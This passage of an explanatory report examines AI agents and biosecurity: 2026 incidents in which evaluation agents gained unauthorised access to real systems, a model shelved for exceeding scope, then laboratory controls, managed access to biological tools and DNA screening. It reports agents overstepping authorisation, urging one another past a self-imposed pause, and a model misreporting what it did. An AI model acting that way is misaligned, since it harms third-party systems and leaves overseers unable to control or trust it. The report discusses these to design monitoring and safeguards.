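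Tasks that may have been impossible contributed a lot to the trouble. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems in the test (22 percent), and these made up 93 percent of the problems that the agents discussed with one another. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried increasingly risky strategies. They also adopted one another's goals. One agent paused after reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to a real company's systems. Another then posted an order to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline.

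OpenAI could have caught this earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not realise what was happening. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the incident, but OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). The account of the earlier warnings therefore depends mostly on OpenAI.

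OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with the outside company that provided the test environment. The models mostly assumed that the real systems were part of the exercise.

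The three models behaved differently when they saw signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised this in all four of its runs and carried on. Mythos 5 suspected it, but then convinced itself again that everything was simulated. A newer research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic notes that this is consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. It considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning how well the models act on what people intend. That seems fair for the way the incidents began, but it is generous to Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that its targets were real.

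In September, OpenAI shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It sometimes continued a task without asking permission, or used outside tools when that could be unsafe, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. It was also less reliable than its predecessor at explaining what it had done.

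The same model had improved at finishing difficult tasks instead of stopping early, and Jain said it was hard to balance this persistence against staying within its permissions. Laboratories face the same problem when choosing an agent. Scientists want one that keeps going when an experiment gets difficult, but such an agent may treat a locked database as just another difficulty.

It isn't clear whether newer models are getting better overall at staying within their permissions. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra, which it released, stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Both could be right, since a model can improve on one set of tests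 and get worse on another.

### Whether the same could happen in a laboratory

None of these incidents involved a biology laboratory. They may still be relevant because laboratories may use the same kinds of model, as some already do with Claude and GPT-5. Research also includes many tasks that may be impossible, and OpenAI's agents misbehaved most seriously on such tasks. Laboratories may also be slow to notice an intrusion. Two of the three organisations that Claude got into had not detected the intrusion when Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third.

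Some people who work on AI risk already connect the two fields. Jason Hausenloy, policy lead at the Center for AI Safety, told The Irish Times that he anticipated a moment of alarm about AI and biology, and that the next year might bring another disruption on the scale of the Hugging Face attack or "a real societal-scale bioweapon incident." He did not suggest that an agent would start such an incident by itself.

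A counterargument is that physical work is slower and easier to see than work on a computer. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the model scanned about 9,000 internet targets. No agent could run 9,000 experiments unnoticed in an ordinary laboratory, where each one uses supplies and machine time and people often have to load the samples or approve the run. In Anthropic's own wet lab, for example, people do all the physical work. The test conditions were also unusual, because both companies had told their models to break into something and had turned off some of the usual safeguards. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what Claude did.

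These are good reasons to think that an agent is much less likely to make something dangerous than to break into a computer. They are weaker where a laboratory has automated the loading and lets the agent work overnight, because nobody may be there to see what it does. They also don't apply to harm an agent can do through software alone, such as altering experiment records or sending an order to a cloud laboratory, which would then have to rely on its own checks on customers.

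The incidents therefore provide little evidence about how likely a biological disaster is, but much better evidence that a laboratory can't rely on telling an agent what not to do or assume that its barriers work. Anthropic and its partner both believed the test machines were offline, and neither had checked carefully enough.

### Controls on a protein experiment

In the protein experiment, better controls might limit the scientist's agent to what it needs, which is the list of 40 samples, the measurements and the use of three machines. It can do its work without the rest of the laboratory's data, a web browser or an email account.

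*PUDA* (2026), a proposed system for self-driving laboratories, limits an agent to commands that people have reviewed. The agent can choose a command and fill in details such as a volume, but it can't rewrite the code that controls the machine during an experiment. The Frontier Model Forum describes another proposal, that no agent should combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with outsiders. A hijacked agent with no outside connection could still ruin the measurements, but it couldn't send them to a rival.

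The agent should not have the authority to buy materials or the password to a supplier's website. If it runs short of a chemical, it can add a request to a list, and someone with purchasing authority can decide whether to place the order. This also protects against a dishonest scientist, provided that the buyer is a different person and asks about unusual requests instead of approving everything on the list.

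Before the machines start, software can test the plan in a simulation. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) proposes a virtual copy of the laboratory that rejects plans which would overfill a container, make machines collide or combine incompatible chemicals. The scientist then sees which samples the plan would use, and how much of each, before approving or refusing the physical run. *PUDA* allows a similar pause before an agent moves instruments, heats equipment or uses up samples.

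Both a simulation and a tired scientist may miss a biological hazard. Liu and colleagues suggest adding a separate chemical-safety agent, which could assess hazards before a person approves a campaign. In biology, biosafety committees already do some of this work, and their review is still needed when software is used. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) says that institutional approval and on-site training remain necessary even where software controls what an agent may do.

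The laboratory also needs a log of every tool call (each use of software or an instrument) and all the data the agent opens. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 2* recommends recording the original goal, changes to the plan, requests for more access, and each human approval or refusal. The agent should not be able to edit the log. An agent's own summary is a poor substitute, because GPT-6.1 Astra did not always accurately disclose what it had done.

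The Toronto experiment gives an idea of what such a log contains. The software refused or deferred 12 of the agent's 465 tool calls in the main campaign, or about 2.6 percent. Most of these requests were harmless, such as those to measure samples already in the queue. One was made before the researcher had given the agent permission to act. When the software refused it, the agent asked the researcher to review the request and grant that permission, as a laboratory would want. Twelve such requests are too few to show that the agent would always do so.

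Command logs don't show everything that happens on the bench. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* proposes matching each line of the agent's code with video of the robot and a history of each sample. Foaming samples might mislead a human reviewer who has only the command log, as they misled Claude at Genentech, but video could show the foam.

Finally, someone must be able to stop the run. The emergency stop has to halt the machines as well as the agent, because the machines may be running a program that no longer depends on the agent. The laboratory also has to decide in advance how the machines can stop safely, so that a robotic arm doesn't halt while holding an open container. Liu and colleagues built an emergency stop but never tested it during physical operation, so their campaign doesn't show whether it works.

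A stop button also helps only if someone presses it in time. On 20 September, during a training run for a different OpenAI model, an agent that was supposed to be offline reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that a monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours. A laboratory instrument that takes 15 minutes per sample could process ten more samples in that time. For serious alarms, the software should probably pause the machines first and let a person decide whether to restart them. False alarms would then waste some time and perhaps some samples, but that is acceptable where a mistake could be dangerous.

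### Why monitoring agents differs from monitoring chats

Barriers built into individual biological AI tools appear insufficient on their own, so the Frontier Model Forum also recommends controls on the models, the software around them and the systems where they run. It advises developers to monitor agents differently from chatbots, because an agent's warning signs may be spread across tool calls, code, data access and many steps. In a chat, warning signs are more likely to appear in a single question or answer.

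The protein agent might open a file from another project, write a short script and ask for permission to use an extra chemical. Each action might be reasonable, and a classifier that read only the agent's messages to the scientist might miss them all. Someone who saw all three might ask why a simple measurement needed them. *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 2* therefore treats the agent's evolving plan as the thing to supervise.

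Checking whether an agent stays within its permissions is easier in one respect than looking for malicious people in chats. The laboratory has the agent's approved task in writing, so it can compare the agent's actions with that task without guessing at a motive. The comparison works less well for a vague task such as "improve this protein", which could include almost anything, than for a specific one such as "measure these 40 samples".

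Several agents working together are harder to monitor than one. The Forum's brief on agent security points out that they may work in parallel and influence one another, which makes it impractical for a person to check every output. OpenAI's agents influenced one another through messages they were not supposed to be able to exchange. A monitor that examined each agent separately could have missed that they were cooperating.

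It is also unclear who could see enough to monitor an agent. An AI developer can see the requests that reach its model, but perhaps not what a robot did afterwards. The laboratory can see the robot, but may not have staff who can recognise a hijacked agent. The Forum says that developers are not in a position to monitor the wider ecosystem of biological tools, and calls for developers, toolmakers, governments and researchers to coordinate. A laboratory that runs an open-weight model on its own computers would have to do all the monitoring itself.

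### The cost of waiting for a person

Laboratories hope to save time by using agents, in large part, and waiting for human approval reduces that saving. If the Toronto agent had needed approval for every sample, most of the work it did during its longest stretch without a message from the researcher would have had to wait.

How much approvals slow an agent depends on how quickly someone responds. Suppose an agent makes 20 measurements that take 15 minutes each, five hours in all. If a person takes ten minutes (an assumed figure) to approve each one, the total rises to eight hours and 20 minutes. If the agent without approvals is three times as fast as the old method, as at Carnegie Mellon, the old method would take 15 hours, so the agent would still be much faster. But if the agent asked for approval at six in the evening and nobody answered until nine the next morning, that single request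 would add 15 hours and make the agent slower than the old method.

The agent's reasoning takes little time by comparison. When Liu and colleagues replayed the Toronto data in a simulation, the agent spent 10 to 24 minutes reasoning in campaigns limited to 8 to 24 measurements. Repeated approvals could easily become the slowest part of such a campaign after the measurements. The pressure to remove these approvals will probably grow as agents make fewer obvious mistakes.

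Asking people for more approvals doesn't always make the work safer, because approval fatigue can lead them to click through requests passively. The Forum warns that this may create an "illusion of oversight."

A better arrangement is to approve a narrow batch of work once and require new approval whenever something important changes. In the protein experiment, the scientist could approve all 40 measurements together. The agent would have to ask again before using different samples, introducing a new chemical or changing the goal. A second person could make the riskier decisions. For work with dangerous pathogens, approving each run separately is worth the delay because one unauthorised run could do so much harm.

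The burden of waiting for approval also varies with the experiment. Ten minutes hardly matters when cells take a week to grow, but it matters a great deal to a laboratory that runs hundreds of short tests a day. An agent in the faster laboratory could also repeat a mistake more times before anyone noticed, so the laboratories with the most to gain from skipping approvals may be the ones that most need a reliable automatic stop.

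## Controls on biological tools, data, DNA orders and automated laboratories

AI developers can vet their customers and laboratories can limit their own agents, but neither controls the protein-design programs that university groups post online or the companies that turn designs into DNA. Checks on these programs and companies still work when someone uses an open-weight model that no developer can monitor.

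### Grading biological tools by risk

The most detailed plan for biological AI tools comes from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that also works on biological threats. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes four risk levels, with stricter rules at each higher level about who may use a tool. It draws on interviews and a workshop, so it reflects informed opinion rather than a trial of what stops impostors.

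A tool's level depends mainly on how much it could help someone design or produce something dangerous. A tool may belong at a higher level if it was trained on new experimental data, can produce working designs unlike anything in nature, or works across many kinds of organism.

As with open-weight language models, the host loses control of a tool once people download it. If people use the tool through a programming interface, they never get a copy, so the host can watch for unusual use and cut off their access. Carter and Butchello therefore let a host that offers a tool only through an interface apply the rule for the level below.

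| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who may download the full model | Who may use it through an interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2 (low) | A general model of proteins or genomes, with no experimental validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3 (medium) | Redesigns one virus that gene therapies commonly use as a carrier | Legitimate users with a reason to need it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
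| 4 (high) | Learnt from the genomes of high-risk pathogens, with new experiments to validate it | Legitimate users with a specific project | Legitimate users with a reason to need it |

Some companies already do something similar, partly for commercial reasons. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures, through an interface, but only noncommercial users, such as academics, can download the model's weights (the numbers set during training).

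The levels are less precise than they look in the table. A full risk assessment requires people who understand how weapons programmes work, and many developers don't know any. Those developers would have to grade their own tools by comparing them with examples like these. A developer who wants many users, or wants to publish in a journal that requires open code, has a reason to choose a low level.

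### One applicant

In a hypothetical case, a university postdoctoral researcher working on gene therapy for an inherited eye disease wants to use the level 3 tool in the table to improve the virus that carries the treatment into cells.

If the host offers an interface, she gives her university email address and the host checks that the university has a legitimate interest in such tools. If the host doesn't know the university, it looks for a website or other public information. Carter and Butchello compare this to the simple registration that many scientific databases already require.

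She then decides to download the full model to adapt it to her own results. The host now has to verify her identity more thoroughly, perhaps through a video call or a government identity document. It also looks for signs that she belongs to the scientific community, such as publications, and asks why she needs the model. She takes a training module on preventing misuse, if one exists, and signs a licence that forbids her to share the model. For a level 4 tool, the host would also examine her project plans. It might ask for grant documents or evidence of the university's support, or contact a colleague who knows about the work.

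A dishonest scientist with the same job as an honest one would pass these checks, just as they would pass developers' vetting. Asking a colleague helps a little, because an insider working alone would have to deceive someone who understands the project.

The checks are much more effective against an anonymous chatbot user, who would have to invent a career or steal someone's identity. A few of the experts interviewed thought that an interface with basic identity checks would also make it less likely that language models and other bots could use a tool. But an agent that works through the postdoctoral researcher's account has the access she was approved for, and the host may not be able to tell whether she or the agent sent a request.

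### Asking institutions to vouch for users

*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes moving much of this vetting from the host to the researcher's institution. The idea comes from "know your customer" rules, which require banks to verify their customers' identities to help combat money laundering.

Their proposal has three tiers. In the first, a researcher applies through her institution, which confirms her identity and vouches for her intended use. The host decides which institutions to trust, and requires more of them for riskier tools. It also refuses people on government sanctions lists and anyone convicted under biological weapons laws. In the second tier, software compares the tool's outputs with known pathogens and hazardous functions. The third tier checks each user's activity over time for patterns that don't fit their declared research.

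NTI's framework treats the postdoctoral researcher's university mainly as evidence about her, whereas here the university is accountable for her. If it repeatedly vouched for people who caused problems, all its researchers could lose access, so it has a strong reason to check people carefully before vouching for them.

Feldman and colleagues also argue that content filters work poorly for biology. People can get around lists of forbidden words. Software that compares a sequence with known pathogens will miss a new design that resembles none of them. Nobody can yet reliably predict from a sequence whether it would cause disease.

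This is a good argument against relying on filters alone, but Feldman and colleagues still use a filter as their second tier. They change the response to an alarm. In their example, a researcher developing an influenza vaccine produces sequences that resemble viral proteins. The software flags them, a reviewer sees that they fit the project, and the work continues. If someone who claimed to be analysing mitochondrial genomes produced the same sequences, the reviewer would investigate further. The software only has to detect that a sequence is unexpected, without determining whether it is dangerous.

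Other specialists are more optimistic about filters. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026) lists classifiers for the inputs and outputs of biological design tools among its measures. The criticism also applies less to chatbots, because their users generally explain in words what they want, which gives a classifier more information than a bare sequence does.

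Of the three tiers, monitoring behaviour offers the most protection against an insider, because it doesn't depend on a vetted person staying honest. It could also catch an AI agent that departs from its task, whether or not anyone intended it to. Vouching mostly keeps out people who lack an institution's backing.

Feldman and colleagues think few honest people would lose out, since a design has little practical use without laboratory tests, which usually require an institution or a formal collaboration. They may be too optimistic about small companies. The founder of Mithril Medicine, for example, would have needed one of his outside laboratories to sponsor him. The proposal allows sponsorship, but the sponsor risks its own access.

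The law requires banks to check their customers, but Feldman and colleagues want hosts to start checking users voluntarily, so the comparison with banks does not extend to enforcement. They see the voluntary approach as an advantage because nobody has to wait for legislation, but a host that skipped the checks could attract everyone the others had rejected. To address this, they propose a shared list of banned users and institutions, which would work only among the hosts that use it. Sharing the list would also make a mistaken ban far more damaging, so anyone banned would need access to a quick and independent appeal.

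### Restricting new data

One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees described biological AI tools as a condensed form of their training data. Anyone with a model's code, its training data and enough computing power can build an equivalent model, so restricting access to the data can also restrict access to the tool.

A proposal in the journal Science in February 2026 would sort biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, with tighter access controls as the potential for misuse rises. It covers only new data, because scientists around the world have already copied the public databases and no rule could get all those copies back.

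New data may still make a large difference. Carter and Butchello call data a key bottleneck for biological AI tools, particularly those for pathogens, and say that tools trained on new experimental results may have unique capabilities. A rule for new data would do almost nothing at first but would become more useful as new results accumulated. If the data already public are enough to build a dangerous tool, the rule will have come too late.

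Some mild restrictions on biological data already exist. GISAID, a database that shares the genomes of influenza and other viruses, requires users to register with an institutional email address and accept its terms. Steph Guerra of RAND told Axios that she wants large public projects to produce the data needed to cure diseases, with tiered access to the datasets most open to misuse. Axios also notes that restricting public data could slow science.

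Data levels would affect chatbot users only indirectly, because the models they use would have learnt less. An insider who produces data has access to it before anyone else can assign it a level. In a laboratory that connects its records to an AI agent, a level is useful only if it also limits what the agent can read.

### CEPI's planned system

CEPI, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, funds vaccine development and plans to put several of these controls into one system. In *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI’s Pandemic Preparedness Engine*, Carter and Olsen describe a platform whose AI agents would help with tasks including tracking pathogens, designing vaccines and preparing applications to regulators. CEPI hopes the platform will contribute to the 100 Days Mission, an international goal of having a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat.

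Researchers, public health officials and vaccine manufacturers around the world would use the platform, with stricter checks for access to riskier data or tools. CEPI also plans cybersecurity measures, safeguards on individual tools, and a federated design that avoids gathering all the data in one place. An autonomous "biosecurity agent" could monitor the whole system and flag possible misuse.

A supervising agent could detect the kind of combined risk the Frontier Model Forum warned about, such as several low-risk tools connected into a riskier process. But it could have the same weaknesses as the agents it monitors, especially if they all run on the same model.

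CEPI must also decide how to vet people during an outbreak, when many new users may need access at once and reviewers have little time. It intends to set clear, objective criteria in advance, but participants at a March 2026 workshop in Nairobi stressed that judgments about whom to trust should depend on context. These aims partly conflict, because an objective rule is quick and predictable, but one written with large universities in mind could exclude a small public laboratory close to the outbreak.

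Technical work on the platform has just begun, so there is no record yet of how well its controls perform. CEPI's choice of managed access is also weaker support for NTI's framework than it seems, because Sarah Carter co-wrote the accounts of both, and the philanthropy Sentinel Bio funded NTI's report and is working with CEPI on the platform's security.

### DNA orders

A design on a computer can't infect anyone until someone makes it. Laboratories have long ordered synthetic DNA online from specialist companies, which can check each order. In this check, called synthesis screening, software compares the ordered sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and the supplier verifies the customer.

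According to Carter and Butchello, customers who order harmless sequences generally need only an institutional affiliation. If a sequence resembles part of a pathogen, suppliers often ask for documents and the signed approval of the institution's biosafety officer. These checks are stricter than anything NTI proposes for AI tools, which is reasonable because obtaining DNA is a physical step closer to harm.

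AI could weaken screening as well as make it more necessary. Guerra told RAND that one of the three main risks her team considers is AI that helps someone get past controls on materials. Microsoft and IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation, tested how well screening software recognised sequences that AI tools had altered. They put the study's riskiest data and software behind tiered access.

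Screening of DNA orders in the United States was largely voluntary until recently. An open letter in June 2026 called for mandatory screening, and on 5 November the White House partly met that call with a policy called NSTM-6. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal life-sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

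To qualify, a supplier must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA), verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, will test the screening systems. The previous framework relied on suppliers to vouch for themselves. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of Science's report on the policy, the Stanford University biologist Drew Endy called the change real progress. But he said that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money to do it.

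A grantee who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for it for up to five years. One researcher's violation can also count against the whole institution.

Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals are exempt. Some suppliers will probably screen every customer because running two systems is awkward, but those with only privately funded customers have little reason to pay for screening. The exemption therefore covers some of the people screening is most useful against, such as chatbot users with no laboratory job, who are unlikely to have a federal grant. Whether anyone checks their orders still depends on the supplier.

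Congress could close this gap. The Senate bill, S. 3741, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). That bill and a House bill, H.R. 10197, were both pending in mid-November. NTI wants Congress to combine them into a law that covers all suppliers, whoever their customers are, and hopes this will happen early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Sponsors would then have to reintroduce the bills, because unfinished legislation expires at the end of each Congress.

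The UK government issued voluntary screening guidance in 2024. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of a wider Biotech Act, which needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states. American rules may affect foreign suppliers in the meantime. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that these suppliers may adopt screening to keep their access to the American market, even without a treaty.

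*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If exactly 80 percent screened and nine in ten of those passed the tests, an attacker who chose a supplier at random would face effective screening 72 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.9). Real attackers would look for the weakest supplier, so Sentinel Bio also wants to keep it hard to tell which suppliers might let an order through.

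DNA order screening works the same way whether a person or an AI agent places the order, and it doesn't rely on the AI model to refuse harmful requests. It is weaker against insiders, because an order that would look alarming from a stranger may be routine for an insider's laboratory.

Suppliers could judge such orders better if they knew how the customer had designed the sequence. In *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools*, Berke, Kilian and colleagues (2026) propose a design log that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. Each entry would contain a mathematical fingerprint of the one before it, so an altered entry would no longer match the fingerprint stored in the next. They say the necessary technology is mature, and the bigger obstacles are deciding who would run the system, limiting the burden on researchers, and finding people able to review the logs. A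 log could reveal that a design did not come from the project a customer described, but even an accurate log wouldn't prove why the customer took each step.

### Laboratories that don't need to order

A laboratory that already has a pathogen in its freezer doesn't have to order any DNA, so no supplier sees what it does. Oversight depends instead on its own safety committee, its stock records and any rules on select agents.

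Some laboratories can also make DNA on the premises with a machine called a benchtop synthesiser. NSTM-6 extends screening to these machines. Federally funded laboratories will have to buy them from certified suppliers, and each machine must block any job that a verified screening system has not authorised. NIST will set conditions for limited offline use. This control is built into the machine, unlike an instruction to an AI agent, so it should apply to the agent, the scientist and someone using the scientist's stolen password.

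However, the policy applies only to new machines. According to 王, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told Science that many synthesisers already in use remain open to misuse. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back old machines, but doesn't require them to.

Older synthesisers are a particular concern in laboratories that connect AI agents to their equipment. If an agent could design a sequence and send it to an older machine, nobody outside the laboratory would have a chance to object. The laboratory could require its own screening software to approve every job, with settings the user can't change. Gronvall also points out that scientists have many ways to alter DNA without making it from scratch, so even perfect screening would leave other routes to a dangerous pathogen.

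### Cloud laboratories

Cloud laboratories are an obvious place for checks because they have the equipment and skilled staff that most chatbot users lack. They could check customers fairly simply, using the same methods as DNA suppliers. Checking the experiment is harder. Software can compare a DNA sequence with a list, but a request to a cloud laboratory is a series of steps, many of which are common to harmless and harmful work.

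NTI's framework only partly covers this. Its checks are designed for users who will receive only computer output. Carter and Butchello say that tools connected to laboratory robots may need additional oversight, but leave the details to others.

The American DNA measures affect cloud laboratories mostly through the orders they place. According to NTI, NSTM-6 places duties on suppliers and on recipients of federal funding. If a cloud laboratory ordered DNA for a remote customer, the supplier would screen the sequence but might see only the laboratory's name, not the customer's. The Senate bill also focuses on gene synthesis providers, but it would require a review of gaps in federal biosecurity powers, which could include this one.

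In October 2026, the US Treasury proposed a rule that would restrict American investment in certain foreign technology, including "laboratory automation or cloud lab infrastructure," according to National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes to Include Biotechnology as Prohibited Technology under COINS Act*. The rule is meant to limit what foreign rivals can develop and would not require laboratories to vet their customers.

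Good customer checks would keep out most outsiders, but they would do little to stop a dishonest employee of an approved customer or an AI agent that the customer had connected to the laboratory. In those cases, someone has to examine the experiment itself. A cloud laboratory could reasonably run familiar, low-risk work automatically and send anything involving a pathogen, a toxin or an unfamiliar type of experiment to a biologist for review. It should also give the DNA supplier the name of the customer who requested the experiment.

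### RAND's nine measures

Since every control so far has gaps, the August 2026 report from RAND recommends using many together. RAND divides its nine measures into four groups:

- Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools. They include safeguards for open-weight models and managed access to sensitive systems.
- One expands the screening of customers and products to more of the biological materials that someone could use to make a weapon.
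- Two detect misuse, by monitoring the use of AI models in real time and by sharing warning signs between companies, agencies and governments.
- Three aim to deter attacks through early warning, attribution (finding out who was responsible) and a rapid response to outbreaks.

The measures support one another. Managed access makes monitoring possible, because a host can monitor a biological tool only if users don't have their own copies. A DNA supplier's report is more informative if investigators can compare it with warnings from an AI developer. Records of tool use and DNA orders could help trace an attacker, which makes deterrence more credible. A fast vaccine response also makes an attack less attractive by reducing the harm it could do, which is why RAND, according to Axios, treats public health preparedness as a deterrent.

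Several layers of checks work best when the checks are independent. If an attacker has to pass three independent checks and each stops half of all attempts, only one attempt in eight succeeds (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). But the checks may not be independent, because NTI's framework, the know-your-customer proposal and customer checks by DNA suppliers all rely heavily on whether someone belongs to a recognised institution. A real employee with harmful plans could pass all three for the same reason, so three checks might be hardly better than one against that person.

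The controls that help against insiders check something other than affiliation, for example by looking for unexpected outputs or changes from the approved project, or by requiring a second person's review. These controls also work better than affiliation checks against a misbehaving AI agent, which normally has its user's credentials. Affiliation checks already help a good deal against a chatbot user with no institution.

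RAND also finds that several of the measures lose effectiveness if the United States acts alone. An attacker refused by an American supplier could try one in another country, and warning signs are easy to miss if countries don't share them.

### The cost to science and to poorer countries

Like developers' access programmes, most of these controls are easiest to satisfy for scientists at rich, well-known universities. People Carter and Butchello interviewed warned that the usual evidence of legitimacy is biased against newer and poorer institutions, especially in the Global South. Many wanted flexible criteria, and one wanted a person rather than software to decide. This would be fairer, but it takes more staff and, as with developers' programmes, could also help impostors.

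Managed access may sometimes help poorer scientists. A free download is of limited use to someone without powerful computers or the skill to set up the model. A hosted interface can supply the computing power and handle the setup, so a small laboratory might find a restricted tool easier to use than an open one. Interviewees expected hosting to be expensive, so NTI asks research funders to offer it at little or no cost to developers who manage access properly.

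American national laboratories told Carter and Butchello that they had the computers, lawyers and procedures to run such a system, but scientists abroad might find it hard to use a platform owned by the US government. Some scientists might also refuse to identify themselves to any platform, for fear that their research interests would make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation.

Openness also serves science, because other researchers need a model's code, data and weights to check its results and improve it. Most journals require authors to share their data and tools, so a scientist who restricts a tool may have fewer places to publish. A platform could give reviewers full access under a confidentiality agreement, but giving the same access to everyone who might later find an error would be harder.

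The best defence of NTI's approach is that few tools should need strict controls. Carter and Butchello expect levels 3 and 4 to contain fewer tools than the lower levels, and level 1 tools would remain completely open. The controls would hinder science far more if nervous developers graded ordinary tools as dangerous. Independent review would help to prevent developers from grading tools too high or too low.

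DNA screening should be little trouble for most scientists if suppliers can clear harmless orders quickly, and one of Sentinel Bio's targets is to keep it inexpensive and convenient for legitimate customers. University biosafety officers may have to do the work instead, and the genetic engineer Kevin Esvelt expects NSTM-6 to increase their workload greatly. The policy's penalties could also make universities hesitate to sponsor visiting scholars or independent researchers, if one person's violation can threaten the whole institution's funding. Under the know-your-customer proposal, such people would get access through sponsorship.
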